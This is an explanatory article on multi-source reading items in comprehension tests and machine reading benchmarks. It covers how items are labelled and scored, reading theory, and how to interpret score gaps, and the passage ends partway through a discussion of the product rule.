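# Multi-source reading items in machine reading-comprehension benchmarks

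## What a multi-source reading item is

A multi-source reading item is a test question that a reader can answer only by combining two or more independently written texts. An *item* is one scored question together with the text or texts it concerns. School examiners write such questions, as do researchers who measure how well computer programs read. The researchers usually use a reading-comprehension benchmark, which is a fixed collection of texts, questions about them, and an answer key. Anyone can score a program's answers against the key and compare the result with the score of another program or a person.

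*English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2021) surveyed 60 English datasets and found that every one had a passage, a question and an answer. The answer may be a missing word, a choice among options, a yes or no, a stretch of words copied from the passage, or text in the program's own words. For SQuAD, one of the best-known benchmarks, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. A typical item pairs a paragraph about rain with the question of what makes precipitation fall, and the correct answer is "gravity". In a hand-checked sample of 192 questions, 13.6% required the reader to combine several sentences. Even those sentences come from one paragraph, so the questions are single-source items, meaning they can be answered from one text.

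### A library, two texts and four questions

In this invented example, Text A is a notice that the Elm Street library posted on 3 March: "Rosa Vale runs the Elm Street library. The library opens at 9 on Saturdays." Text B is a newspaper report of 12 June: "Rosa Vale grew up in Porto. Since May the Elm Street library has opened at 10 on Saturdays."

| Item | Question | Answer | Texts the reader needs |
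|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Who runs the Elm Street library? | Rosa Vale | A |
| Q2 | In which city did the person who runs the Elm Street library grow up? | Porto | A, then B |
| Q3 | By how many hours did Saturday opening move? | One | A and B, in either order |
| Q4 | Why do the texts give different opening times? | The notice dates from March, and the library changed its hours in May | A and B, with their dates |

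Q1 is a single-source item. The other three are multi-source items, and A and B are both *supporting texts* for them because each holds part of the evidence. For Q2, the reader has to get Rosa Vale's name from the notice before the newspaper report is useful, although a reader with only the report could take the *shortcut* of guessing Porto, the only city in it. Q3 requires two facts and a subtraction. Neither text gives the answer to Q4, so the reader has to notice that they disagree and look at who wrote what, and when. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, includes this skill in its 2018 reading framework. It says that when texts conflict, a reader typically has to assign each claim to its source and judge how sound the claim is or how credible the source is.

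### Scoring the answers

Where the program picks from options, or where a marker can call each answer right or wrong, the score is *accuracy*: the share of questions it gets right. Free wording makes trouble for this. Suppose the key to Q1 is "Rosa Vale" and the program answers "the librarian Rosa Vale". *Exact match* gives full credit only for an answer identical to the key, so the program gets nothing. *Word-overlap F1* gives partial credit. Under the rules that Rajpurkar and colleagues set for SQuAD, the marker first drops articles and punctuation, which leaves "librarian Rosa Vale". Two of those three words are in the key, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the key are in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 combines the two:

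F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

If the key lists several acceptable answers, the program receives its highest F1 score against any of them, and the benchmark reports the average over all questions. Exact match and F1 can be far apart even for people. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against those of the others, human performance was 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. The mismatches arose mostly because one person had included a few words that another had left out.

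Most systems now tested on these benchmarks are language models, which tend to answer in whole sentences. This lowers their F1 scores considerably, even when the answers are correct. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the key is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" scores 1.00, while "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. (This counts the article "the", which SQuAD's rules ignore, giving 0.50.) In the same paper, changing only the instruction on how to phrase answers raised one model's average F1 from 18.7 to 52.9 on a benchmark about long-running conversations.

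Many researchers therefore use a second language model to judge whether an answer is right, given the question and the key. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures with human marking of 1,288 answers. The correlation with the human marks was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of the three model judges, which did well on numbers and less well on answers such as job titles.

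The choice of measure can affect comparisons between kinds of item. Q1 has a two-word answer and Q4 needs a sentence, so under F1 a program could lose more on Q4 through phrasing alone. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports a similar effect, though it compares two ways of giving a model its texts, either as the whole document or as only the passages that a search step has picked out. When a model judge replaced F1, the order of the test conditions stayed the same, but the difference between the two methods on answerable questions grew.

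### Sources, hops, length, distractors and distance

Multi-source items tend to be long, take several steps to answer and include irrelevant material, and writers often confuse these properties with one another. Small changes to the library example show how they differ.

**Number of sources.** A source is a text written independently of the others, with its own author, date or purpose. The OECD distinguishes sources in much the same way, by author, publication date and title. A long book or annual report with many sections is one source, and so is a website with many pages, unless some page has a different author or date. A single newspaper page or page of customer reviews can contain several sources. If the library's own notice had ended with the line "Ms Vale grew up in Porto", Q2 would require the same reasoning but would be a single-source item.

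The date rule lets in some weak examples of multi-source items. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduced MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 human-written questions over 800 PDF documents. One of its cross-document questions asks for a Minnesota revenue total for 2014 to 2019, which a reader gets by adding figures from a 2018 report and a 2019 report. The reports count as two sources because their dates differ, but they don't have to offer different points of view, and the answer doesn't depend on who wrote them.

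**Number of hops.** A *hop* is one step of finding a fact. In a two-hop question, the reader needs the first fact to look up the second. Q2 is a two-hop question, but Q3 is not, because a reader can look up the two opening times in either order. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, call the first pattern sequential retrieval and the second parallel retrieval, and they count both as multi-hop. Their automatic question-writer rejects any question that a single passage can answer, but the passages are chunks from a document store, and the check does not consider who wrote them.

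The word "hop" has no settled meaning elsewhere either. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, point out that a hop is sometimes a move between documents and sometimes a move between sections of one long document. Under their own definition, the unit can be a sentence, a document or an image, as long as the question needs more than one. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, instead set the number of hops equal to the number of different documents the model draws on. Under that rule, two dependent steps within one document count as one hop, so the number of hops cannot vary separately from the number of documents.

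Extra hops can make questions harder even when the number of sources stays the same. *NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses 83 novels for questions of one to four hops, each set within a single book. Given only the paragraphs that held the evidence (the *gold evidence*), seven models averaged 94.2% on one-hop questions and 93.2% on four-hop questions. The team then dropped every question that any model had missed and gave the models the rest with the surrounding 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the novel. Accuracy was now 86.4% at one hop and 73.8% at four, a gap of 12.6 points, compared with 1 point when the models saw only the gold evidence.

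**Context length** is the amount of text, in tokens, that the model receives with the question. If 300 pages of council minutes were added to the notice and the newspaper report, answering Q3 would still require the same two sentences. A longer context requires more merging only if the added text matters to the answer, but *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses the number of words in the context as a proxy for the difficulty of multi-hop reasoning, on the assumption that a wordier context has more information to merge. In NovelHopQA, the average score on one-hop questions fell from 86.4% to 81.7% when the context grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, although the added text was irrelevant to the answers and required no extra merging.

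A *distractor text* comes with the item but contains none of the evidence. The council minutes are distractors. A notice from the Oak Street library would be one too, and a more troublesome one because it looks relevant. Adding ten distractors to Text A leaves Q1 a single-source item, even though it then comes with eleven documents. *MUDDLE* (2026) keeps the source document fixed and adds zero, two or four other documents, either close to it in topic or drawn at random. Each added document also makes the context longer. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) avoids this by fixing the context length and changing only the share taken up by misleading passages.

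**Distance between pieces of evidence.** Distance can mean the number of pages between two facts or how much the two passages differ in content. The MADQA team measured both for 186 questions that needed several pages of one document. The page gap had almost no correlation with accuracy (-0.06), while difference in content had a somewhat stronger one (-0.26). Models answered 72.4% of the questions correctly where the evidence pages were most alike and 34.8% where they were least alike, though the second group had only 23 questions. In the library example, a staff profile and a table of opening hours in the same annual report could be less alike in content than two newspaper stories about Rosa Vale.

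### The source gap and the claim under test

The *source gap* is a program's accuracy on single-source items minus its accuracy on multi-source items, in percentage points. It is the simplest way to test whether multi-source items are harder. A program that scores 90% on single-source items and 78% on multi-source items has a source gap of 12. The gap is negative if the program does better on multi-source items.

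Many benchmarks provide no single-source score to compare with the multi-source score. AA-LCR, released by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), has 100 questions over 234 documents, grouped in sets of about 100,000 tokens. The best model at the time scored 69%, and individual human testers typically got 40% to 60% right on a first attempt. The top score on a revised version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, is 88.7%. Every question draws on several documents, so there is no single-source score to compare with these figures, and the errors could come from the length of the sets as easily as from the need to combine documents. Other benchmarks mix single-source and multi-source items. *LitTraceQA* (2026), a set of questions on scientific papers, has 35% of items that need only one paper, and it recommends reporting those separately when the claim is about reasoning across papers.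 A single overall score would hide the gap between the two kinds of item.

The source gap depends on which single-source items are included in the comparison. In MADQA, five models averaged 75.7% on questions that needed pages from different documents and 61.2% on questions that needed several pages of the same document, a gap of -14.5 points. But most of the benchmark's questions need only one page. These are also single-source items, and they are much easier. The four best systems had an error rate of about 13% on them, compared with about 35% on questions that needed several pages of the same document. Including the single-page questions moves the gap towards the positive side without any change in how well the models read across documents.

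The claim that multi-source items are harder has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that multi-source items are usually harder in the tests people use. This could be true simply because those items also tend to be longer or to take more hops. The stronger version is that needing a second source adds difficulty by itself, with hops, length, distractors and distance held equal.

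Several kinds of evidence bear on one version or the other. Theories of reading predict what extra work a reader must do for an item like Q4 but not for Q1. Tests of people measure the source gap for human readers, and benchmark scores measure it for models. Audits of the questions check whether an item is multi-source, for instance with a *leave-one-out test*, which removes each supporting text in turn to see whether anyone can still answer. Controlled experiments change one of the five properties and hold the others constant, which the stronger claim requires. Studies of errors examine where the reading failed. For example, a program that gets Q3 wrong may never have found the newspaper report, or it may have had both opening times and failed to subtract.

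## How test designers classify items that draw on several texts

Computing a source gap requires sorting items into single-source and multi-source. Some test designers classify an item by the texts shown to the reader, some by the texts needed to answer it, and some by where an annotator found the evidence. The same question, with the same texts, can therefore be multi-source in one scheme and single-source in another.

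### PISA's source dimension

In its frameworks for 2009, 2012 and 2015, the OECD described every PISA text on four dimensions: medium (print or electronic), environment (whether readers could add to the text), format and type. The formats were continuous prose, non-continuous material such as tables, mixtures of prose and tables, and "multiple". Because "multiple" refers to the number of texts rather than their layout, two newspaper essays side by side would go under "multiple", with no record that both were prose.

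The OECD's *PISA 2018 Reading Framework* classifies the number of texts separately from their layout. A new dimension called source has the values single and multiple, while format loses the value "multiple" and keeps its other three. A designer can now label a set of texts as both multiple-source and continuous. Sets that the older frameworks called multiple keep that status only if they involve several sources. The OECD's accounts of where the new dimension came from differ slightly. The framework connects it with the old "multiple" format. *How does PISA assess reading?*, an OECD chapter on the 2018 test, relates it to the old environment dimension in the main text but to the "multiple" format in a footnote.

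In PISA, a text that students see on its own counts as single-source even if it names no author or date. A single text can also have *embedded sources*, which are references to other authors or texts. Suppose the newspaper report on the Elm Street library had also said that the notice of 3 March gave 9 o'clock as the Saturday opening time. The report alone would then be enough to answer Q3, the question about how far Saturday opening moved, so Q3 would become a single-source item, although the reader would still be comparing two claims of different origin.

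For the 2018 test, the OECD planned the following shares of tasks.

| What the reader does | Single-source text | Multiple-source text |
|---|---|---|
| Locating information | Scanning and locating: 15% | Searching for and selecting relevant text: 10% |
| Understanding | Representing literal meaning: 15%; integrating and generating inferences: 15% | Integrating and generating inferences: 15% |
| Evaluating and reflecting | Judging how credible a text is, and thinking about its content and form: 20% | Checking texts against each other and handling conflict between them: 10% |
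| Total | 65% | 35% |

The shares are approximate and exclude the reading-fluency questions, in which students judge whether a simple sentence makes sense. The 2015 framework did not split items by source. According to the OECD, earlier PISA tests had focused on single texts, so most of the items needed to reach the 35% had to be new. Nine countries, including Argentina and Viet Nam, took the 2018 test on paper with old items only, and the plan does not describe what their students read.

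Only 25 of the 35 points clearly require the reader to combine texts. In a searching and selecting task, the reader uses headings, authors, dates or links to decide which text to open. A library version would be "Which of these two texts tells you where Rosa Vale grew up?" The reader has to look at both texts at least briefly, but the answer is in one of them. The OECD deliberately made some of these tasks easy, using material such as short notes on a bulletin board or a list of document titles, and it says that tasks with multiple sources are not necessarily harder than tasks with one. The label "multiple-source" therefore covers both scanning a notice board and comparing three articles.

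### One set of texts, both kinds of item

The PISA unit Rapa Nui uses one set of texts for both single-text and multiple-text items. In the OECD's description, the student is preparing for a lecture by a professor who has done field work on Rapa Nui (Easter Island). The texts are the professor's blog, a review of Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*, and an article from an online science magazine. The blog ends with the question of what happened to the large trees that once grew on the island. The student first answers questions about the blog alone, then one about the review, then some about the article, and finally questions that require all the sources. The OECD chose this order because some students can integrate information within one text but struggle to do so across several, and it wanted those students to be able to show what they can do.

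The ELOQUENT lab's data card for *PISA 2018 Reading Literacy* describes a machine-readable version of PISA's released items, covering four units and 28 questions. The lab is a research event that evaluates generative language models, and its *Topical PISA Quiz Task* describes a 2026 task of generating test questions for pupils aged 10 to 15 from a given text. In PISA's on-screen test, each text sits behind a tab, as in a web browser. For each item, the dataset has separate fields for the text of all visible tabs, the tabs the student needs, and a label of "Single" or "Multiple". The lab took the list of needed tabs from PISA's own metadata.

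The first Rapa Nui question asks when the professor started her field work. In the ELOQUENT lab's record, this item is marked "Single", with the blog and the book review both visible but only the blog needed. The third question, also marked "Single" with two tabs visible, asks whether each of five statements from the book review is fact or opinion. From the fourth question on, all three tabs are visible.

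The OECD says students receive only the blog at the start, while the ELOQUENT lab's record has the review there as well. The first question comes with a multiple-source text on either account, because the blog includes comments from two readers, Traveler_14 and KB_Island, under the professor's post, and each comment has its own author and date. Students need only one author's words to answer the question.

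Because of those comments, the number of tabs also doesn't equal the number of sources. KB_Island thinks the professor should consider another theory and links to the science article. A question about whether the professor and KB_Island recommend the same reading would require two sources from a single tab.

Average accuracy on the dataset also depends on what counts as one item. The dataset has 49 records for its 28 questions because the lab gives each row of a table question its own record and calls each record an independently scored response. But students were scored on the fact-or-opinion question as a whole, with full credit for five correct rows, partial credit for four and none for fewer. Averaging accuracy over the records therefore counts this single-source question five times.

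Chicken Forum, a unit that PISA tried out in 2018 but left out of the main survey, has only one text, an internet forum thread about giving aspirin to an injured hen. The testing organisation ETS classes the thread as multiple text in its *PISA 2018 Released Field Trial New Reading Items* (2019), because different people wrote the posts at different times. Several of the questions are about a single post. The first asks what a user called Ivana_88 wants to know, and another asks why a user called Avian_Deals joined in (to promote a business). One question does require several posts, because the student has to judge whether each of five is relevant to the topic.

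ETS lists the question about Ivana_88 under "represent literal meaning", a process that appears only in the single-source column of the OECD's plan. That question would have no place in the plan if the OECD had sorted items purely by the text on the screen. The 65% and 35% shares seem to be based on what the task requires, even though the column headings describe texts.

Even when texts conflict, a student may not need both. The unit Cow's Milk, which PISA also dropped after the trial, pairs a dairy company's web page with an article titled "Just Say 'No' to Cow's Milk!" In the last item, three students disagree about whether to keep drinking milk, and the test-taker has to side with one of them and give a reason from at least one of the texts. The ELOQUENT lab's copy of the marking guide gives full credit to a student who agrees with the milk drinker because "Milk has minerals we need to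 be healthy". That reason comes from the dairy page alone, so a student can earn full credit without opening the article, even though the item is meant to test handling conflict, which the OECD's plan counts as a multiple-source process. Several countries also could not mark the item consistently, and the test developers would probably have removed it even if the unit had stayed.

### Passage pairs in the LSAT

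The LSAT is the admission test for US law schools. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs it, labels items by question set. The reading section has four sets, each with some reading material and five to eight questions. Since June 2007, some sets have used a pair of related passages, a format called Comparative Reading. In December 2024, LSAC's *Reading Comprehension* gave a fixed pattern of three sets with a single passage and one with a pair. LSAC now says that a section has three or four single passages and either one pair or none. It has announced further changes from August 2027, but says the skills and types of question will stay the same.

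Each passage in an LSAT pair is shorter than a single passage, so a second source need not add much text. This makes the LSAT a cleaner comparison than Rapa Nui. The OECD notes that Rapa Nui's three texts give students more information to work through than a single-text unit would. The LSAT questions are about how the passages relate, for example as a principle and its application or as a point and a counterpoint. LSAC compares this to a law student reading a trial court's decision together with the appeal decision that overturned it.

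However, LSAC labels the set as a whole, and questions within a set can differ in what a reader needs to answer them. LawHub's *Reading Comprehension Sample Passage Pair* has seven questions on two passages about global warming, adapted from articles of the mid-1990s. Passage A's author warns about melting ice, floods and rising seas, while passage B's author thinks such warnings exaggerate. All seven questions appear under an instruction stating that they are based on the pair.

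Question 9 asks which possible consequence of warming appears in passage B but not in passage A. Two of the five options, growth of the Antarctic ice sheet and major flooding, appear in passage B. Passage A mentions record flooding, so a reader needs both texts to rule out the second option. Question 12 asks how passage B's author would criticise the sea-level predictions in passage A. One option is that they rest on a poor understanding of the hydrological cycle, and passage B ends a paragraph on sea levels with a call for better knowledge of that cycle. A reader could choose this option without seeing passage A, because the question itself mentions the predictions.

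Question 11 has a similar weakness. It asks which phenomenon in passage A is an example of the "evidence" that passage B mentions, and passage B makes clear that this is evidence of melting ice. The five options restate phenomena from passage A, and only one, the break-up of part of the Larsen ice shelf, is about ice, so a reader could choose it without seeing passage A. If the test asked for an answer in the reader's own words, question 11 would need both passages.

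### Labels in machine benchmarks

Researchers who build benchmarks for computer programs use similar words with other meanings. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, surveyed question-answering datasets and sorted them by how much evidence the program receives. They have four categories:

- **Single source:** the program receives one document with the question. The document can be as long as a book.
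- **Multiple sources:** the program receives a collection of documents and has to work out which one is most likely to contain the answer.
- **Partial source:** the documents are necessary but not sufficient, and the program has to add knowledge of its own.
- **No sources:** the program receives only the question, and has to remember the answer or go and find evidence.

"Multiple sources" here means a collection to search. If a program received the library notice, the newspaper report and fifty pages of web results, Q1 (who runs the library?) would fall under multiple sources, even though the notice alone answers it. Q3 fits the description poorly because its answer comes from subtracting one text's opening time from the other's, so no single document is the best candidate. Rogers and colleagues treat combining evidence separately, as a reasoning skill. A researcher who treated their "multiple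 sources" datasets as a collection of multi-source items would mostly be measuring search.

Rogers and colleagues treat their categories as a continuum, with some cases that fall in between. TriviaQA has 95,000 trivia questions, many of them with several documents. The dataset pairs each question with one document at a time, which gives 650,000 combinations of question, answer and evidence, each a single-source problem. Long single documents are also hard to classify, because a program that looks for one relevant passage in a book is also searching.

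Other researchers classify items by how much text the answer depends on. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, Hwang, Kim and Lee (2026) built a dataset called RECo from English exams for Chinese school and college students. Each item is a passage and a statement that the passage may or may not support. Three experts marked the sentences that determine whether the statement is supported and gave each item an *evidence scope*. Of the 776 items, 388 depend on a single sentence, 243 need several sentences, and 145 have insufficient evidence, so the reader has to check the whole passage. In one example, Mia's love of baking appears at the start of the passage and her first place in a contest appears six sentences later, so the statement "Mia loved baking and won first place" has multi-sentence scope.

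Every RECo item uses one passage, so by the definition of a source it is single-source. The scheme still shows that counting pieces of evidence takes judgement. When a sentence contained "she", the experts counted one sentence if the reader would easily know who that was, and two if the reader had to look back to find out. Hwang and colleagues compared the experts' initial labels with the final ones and found an F1 score of 87.0 out of 100, while the best language model reached 74.8. People who count supporting texts should expect some disagreement too, especially where one text only identifies a person whom another text describes.

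Hwang and colleagues also contrast their exam items with HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on more than one Wikipedia article, and say that reading tests in education typically use a single passage. Many do, but the PISA plan and the LSAT's paired passages are exceptions.

*XL-DocBench* (2026) has 1,519 questions about long professional documents, such as annual reports and clinical guidelines, with a median of 211 pages per question. Its abstract describes 165 of the questions (10.9%) as requiring evidence from multiple documents, but the paper later defines the cross-document label more loosely. The label depends on the set of documents a question is grounded in, regardless of which pages experts marked as evidence. The team explains that a question can depend on several PDFs through context, definitions or cross-references, while its marked pages are in only a few of them.

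Suppose a 2018 report defines "active customer" and the 2019 report gives the number of active customers. A question about that number under the 2018 definition depends on both reports, so *XL-DocBench* would classify it as cross-document. But if an expert marks only the page with the number as evidence, a count of files with marked pages would classify the question as single-document. The *XL-DocBench* team therefore believes that its page statistics understate how many questions are cross-document.

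The gap could also come from how the team wrote the questions. A language model drafted them from chapter and section summaries, and for sets of several documents it was instructed to require evidence from at least two PDFs. Human experts then read the full documents and marked the pages that support each answer. Across the whole benchmark, the drafts listed an average of 9.13 evidence pages per question, and the experts marked an average of 2.30. Because the experts marked so many fewer pages, some questions drafted as cross-document may need only one PDF. The team does separate strict multi-PDF cases in its breakdown of evidence pages, and it says reviewers confirmed that the cross-document examples it prints need several PDFs.

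*XL-DocBench* counts each PDF file as one document, whereas PISA distinguishes sources by author, date and title. A newspaper page saved as one PDF would be one document in the benchmark and several sources in PISA.

### Three labelling rules

These schemes come down to three rules for calling an item multi-source.

Some test designers classify an item as multi-source if it comes with texts from at least two sources. The OECD uses this criterion when it applies PISA's source dimension to a text, as with the Chicken Forum thread, and the LSAT's pair format follows it too. The "multiple sources" category of Rogers and colleagues is similar.

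One criterion for a multi-source item is that no single source is enough to answer it. The ELOQUENT dataset applies this rule to tabs instead of sources in its field for needed tabs.

Some test designers classify an item as multi-source when the passages an annotator marked as evidence come from at least two sources. MADQA's cross-document category, for example, covers items whose evidence pages are in different documents. RECo's evidence scope applies the same idea to sentences.

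The table applies the rules to the library questions, assuming that the reader has both texts on the screen each time.

| Question | Texts shown | Texts needed | Evidence location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: Who runs the library? | Multi-source | Single-source: the notice is enough | Single-source: one sentence of the notice |
| Q2: In which city did that person grow up? | Multi-source | Multi-source, unless a reader guesses Porto from the report | Multi-source: one sentence in each text |
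| Q3: By how many hours did Saturday opening move? | Multi-source | Multi-source | Multi-source: one sentence in each text |
| Q4: Why do the opening times differ? | Multi-source | Multi-source | Depends on the annotator |

Q4 is uncertain because its answer depends on dates. The reader needs both the newspaper's sentence about the change in May and the date on the notice, but an annotator might mark only the newspaper's sentence, which would place the evidence in one text instead of two.

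Evidence can also appear in more texts than the reader needs. If the newspaper report had also mentioned that Rosa Vale runs the library, a careful annotator would mark that sentence as well as the one in the notice. Q1 would then be multi-source by evidence location, although a reader could answer it from either text alone. The number of marked texts can therefore be too high when texts repeat each other and too low when one of them supplies only a date or a definition.

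*XL-DocBench*'s label does not exactly match any of the three. Grounding a question in two documents requires more than displaying both, but *XL-DocBench* did not remove each document in turn to test whether the question needed it. Its automatic check did something similar with chapters and sections, so a question can pass by using two chapters of one report.

The choice of rule changes the source gap, even when the program and the questions stay the same. Suppose a test has 100 items with one text each and 100 items with two texts, and half of the two-text items need only one of their texts. A program answers 90% of the one-text items correctly, 90% of the two-text items that need only one text, and 78% of those that need both. Classifying items by texts shown gives scores of 90% on single-source items and 84% on multi-source items, a gap of 6 points. Classifying them by texts needed gives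 90% and 78%, a gap of 12 points. If annotators had marked evidence in only one text for 20 of the 50 items that need both, classifying by evidence location would give a gap of about 10.6 points, provided the program also scored 78% on those 20.

Sorting items by how many texts they show is the easiest method, since anyone can do it without answering the question. It suits experiments on distractors and test planning, where the designer has to decide how many multi-text sets to include. It is a poor basis for claims about combining texts, because it puts items like Q1 in the multi-source group.

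Sorting items by the texts needed to answer them matches the definition of a multi-source item, so claims about how hard such items are should rest on this method. It takes more work, because someone has to try each question with texts missing. The result also depends on factors outside the texts. Answer options can supply the missing information, as in question 11 of the LSAT sample, and a marking guide can accept a reason from one text, as in Cow's Milk. A reader who already knows a lot about the subject may need fewer texts than the designer intended.

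Classifying items by evidence location is most useful after a program answers incorrectly, because a researcher can check whether it opened every page the annotators marked. The other two rules label only the item as a whole, so a researcher can't use them to tell whether the program failed to find the evidence or failed to combine it.

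## What reading across texts demands, and what a score gap can show

A source gap measures how much worse a reader does on multi-source items, but it doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is that independent texts require mental work that a single text does not, which psychologists have theories about. Another is that a question with more steps gives the reader more chances to go wrong, whatever the steps are.

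### Words, propositions and situations

The most influential account of how people understand a text comes from the psychologist Walter Kintsch, who divided the process into levels. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, begin with the linguistic level, at which the reader recognises the words and works out their roles in the sentence. The reader then combines the words into *propositions*, single units of meaning such as "Rosa Vale runs the library". The propositions, linked and grouped by topic, form the *textbase*, the meaning the text itself expresses. Many of the links are cases of *coreference*, where two propositions mention the same person or thing. The reader adds prior knowledge to the textbase to build a *situation model*, a mental model of what the text describes.

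Kintsch and Rawson give the example of two sentences explaining that blood flows from the heart's atria into its ventricles through valves, which open one way like trapdoors. A reader with only a textbase could repeat the sentences and say that they are about valves. To draw correct inferences about how the heart works, the reader also has to remember where the chambers are.

Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020) applied these levels to tests for computer programs in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*. They placed multi-hop reasoning at the textbase level because a reader can link facts without a coherent picture of the whole. On that view, Q2, which asks where the person who runs the library grew up, is a textbase question even though it needs two texts. The reader only has to join two propositions through the name Rosa Vale. An item can therefore draw on several sources and still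 test fairly shallow understanding.

Kintsch's account works best when a text is coherent. A reader who meets the word "spade" may briefly think of both the playing card and the garden tool, then keep the meaning that fits the rest of the text. Saux, Britt and colleagues, in *Building mental models from multiple texts*, point out that readers would drop information that contradicts the rest in the same way. A reader of the two library texts would then keep either 9 o'clock or 10 o'clock, and could not answer Q3 (by how many hours did opening move?) or Q4 (why do the texts differ?).

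### Keeping track of who said what

Perfetti, Rouet and Britt dealt with this problem in 1999 by extending Kintsch's account with a *documents model*, which has two parts. The *integrated mental model* merges the situations the texts describe and keeps rival versions where the texts disagree. The *intertext model* records details of each source, such as who wrote it, when, and why. It also links each source to its content ("the notice gives 9 o'clock") and to the other sources ("the report contradicts the notice").

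In an example from Saux and colleagues, a newspaper blames a forest fire on human exploitation of the forest, while a government statement calls the fire a normal natural process. The two accounts can't both be true, so a reader who concludes that the causes are unclear has kept two situation models and connected them. In the library example, the reader keeps one version in which the library opens at 9 and another in which it opens at 10, each attached to a text and a date. The dates let the reader interpret the contradiction as a change of hours.

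Separate texts are also harder to connect than the parts of one text. They may reach the reader at different times and in different forms, and they differ in structure, genre and style. A single writer can use pronouns, connecting words and repeated terms to show how the parts of a text fit together, but writers working independently cannot link their texts this way.

In an influential experiment behind the intertext model, Braasch and colleagues (2012) gave people short news stories in which two characters commented on the same event. When the characters contradicted each other, with one saying that the audience loved a show and the other that it hated it, readers looked at the sources more often and later remembered better who had said what. Each story was a single text, so the contradiction prompted this extra attention to sources without a second text. Later studies found the same effect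 with sources in separate texts.

Readers don't always make this effort. They can ignore one claim or think up an explanation that makes both true. Saux and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which only a quarter of the undergraduates sampled produced a documents model.

The theory predicts a larger source gap when texts conflict than when they complement each other. A reader can merge complementary texts, as in Q2, and forget which text said what, but also needs the intertext model when texts conflict, as in Q4. A benchmark made up of questions like Q2 could not test this prediction, even if every question required two texts.

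Sugawara and colleagues use these theories of human reading to decide what a test should cover, and do not ask programs to imitate people. Even so, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SCOP*, tested four language models on 4,682 samples and found that the models handled local information better than a document's overall meaning, as psychologists had found with people.

### Six steps on the library questions

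The theories suggest steps that a multi-source item can add. PISA's designers drew on the same work. Pearson's *PISA 2018 Reading Literacy Framework* (2016), an early draft, cites Kintsch on situation models and Perfetti, Rouet and Britt on combining texts.

| Step | In the library example | Questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Choose which text to open for a fact | All four, if both texts are on the screen |
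| Match | See that both texts mean the same Rosa Vale, or the same library | Q2, Q3, Q4 |
| Chain | Use the name in the notice to look up the city in the report | Q2 |
| Compare | Set 9 o'clock beside 10 o'clock | Q3, Q4 |
| Reconcile | Find an explanation under which both texts were right | Q4 |
| Attribute | Keep each time attached to its text and date | Q4 |

Choosing which texts to read takes almost no effort when there are two short ones, but could be the hardest step when there are fifty. According to the Pearson draft, the clues readers use to choose may reveal only part of what a text contains.

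Matching is the cross-text form of coreference. Within a text, grammar helps. Kintsch and Rawson describe an experiment in which people read "Leonard handed Michael a sandwich" and then "Then he passed Carla an apple". Most took "he" to be Leonard, who is the subject of the first sentence, as "he" is of the second. A reader who moves from the notice to the newspaper doesn't have that help. If the newspaper had called Rosa Vale "the Porto-born librarian", the reader would have had to work out that this was the person named in the notice.

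Whether a question requires attribution depends on small details of its wording. Q3 is only about the size of the change, so a reader can answer "one hour" without remembering which text gave which time. If the question were whether the library now opens earlier or later, the reader would have to know which time was the old one.

Single-source items can also require any of the six steps, since one text can give two opening times or quote two people who disagree. But in those cases one author has usually put the relevant facts side by side and made clear that they concern the same library.

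### The product rule and the excess gap

The review *The Contribution of Executive Functions When Reading Multiple Texts* notes that a reader has to understand each text before combining them. Errors in reading single texts therefore carry over into multi-source items and accumulate.

Suppose a program completes each step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. It then completes two steps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and four steps about 66% of the time. If single-source items take one step and multi-source items take two, the program has a source gap of 9 points even though combining sources poses no special difficulty.

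The *excess gap* is the shortfall that this product rule does not predict:

excess gap = product of the step accuracies − observed accuracy

A program might score 90% on questions like "Who runs the Elm Street library?", 90% on questions like "In which city did Rosa Vale grow up?", and 78% on two-step questions like Q2. Its source gap is then 12 points. The product rule predicts a score of 81%, which accounts for 9 points and leaves an excess gap of 3. If the multi-source questions took four steps instead and the program still scored 78%, the product would be 66% and the excess gap about −12, meaning the program did better than the rule predicts.

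Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, applied this calculation, with the sign reversed, to school mathematics. They joined 1,200 pairs of word problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the number of female unicorns in Scotland becomes the volume of Peter's locker. Most models scored lower on the pairs than the product of their accuracies on the separate problems. Within a model family, the cheaper version's shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large as the expensive version's, although the two scored about the same on separate problems.

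The team found two causes. Some models got the first problem wrong because a second problem appeared beside it, even though solving the first didn't depend on the second. Others solved the first problem but missed details in the second, which used the first answer. The test involved no documents, so an excess gap on a reading benchmark could have the same causes, and it does not by itself show that combining several sources is hard.

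### When the product misleads

The product rule is exact only if the steps are independent. In general, the chance of completing two steps is the chance of completing the first times the chance of completing the second *given* that the first succeeded. *PRISMA* (2026), which describes a system for answering multi-hop questions, explains that search steps generally depend on each other because later queries contain earlier answers. For Q2, a researcher can avoid much of this problem by putting the correct name into the second question. "In which city did Rosa Vale grow up?" tests the second step as if the first had succeeded.

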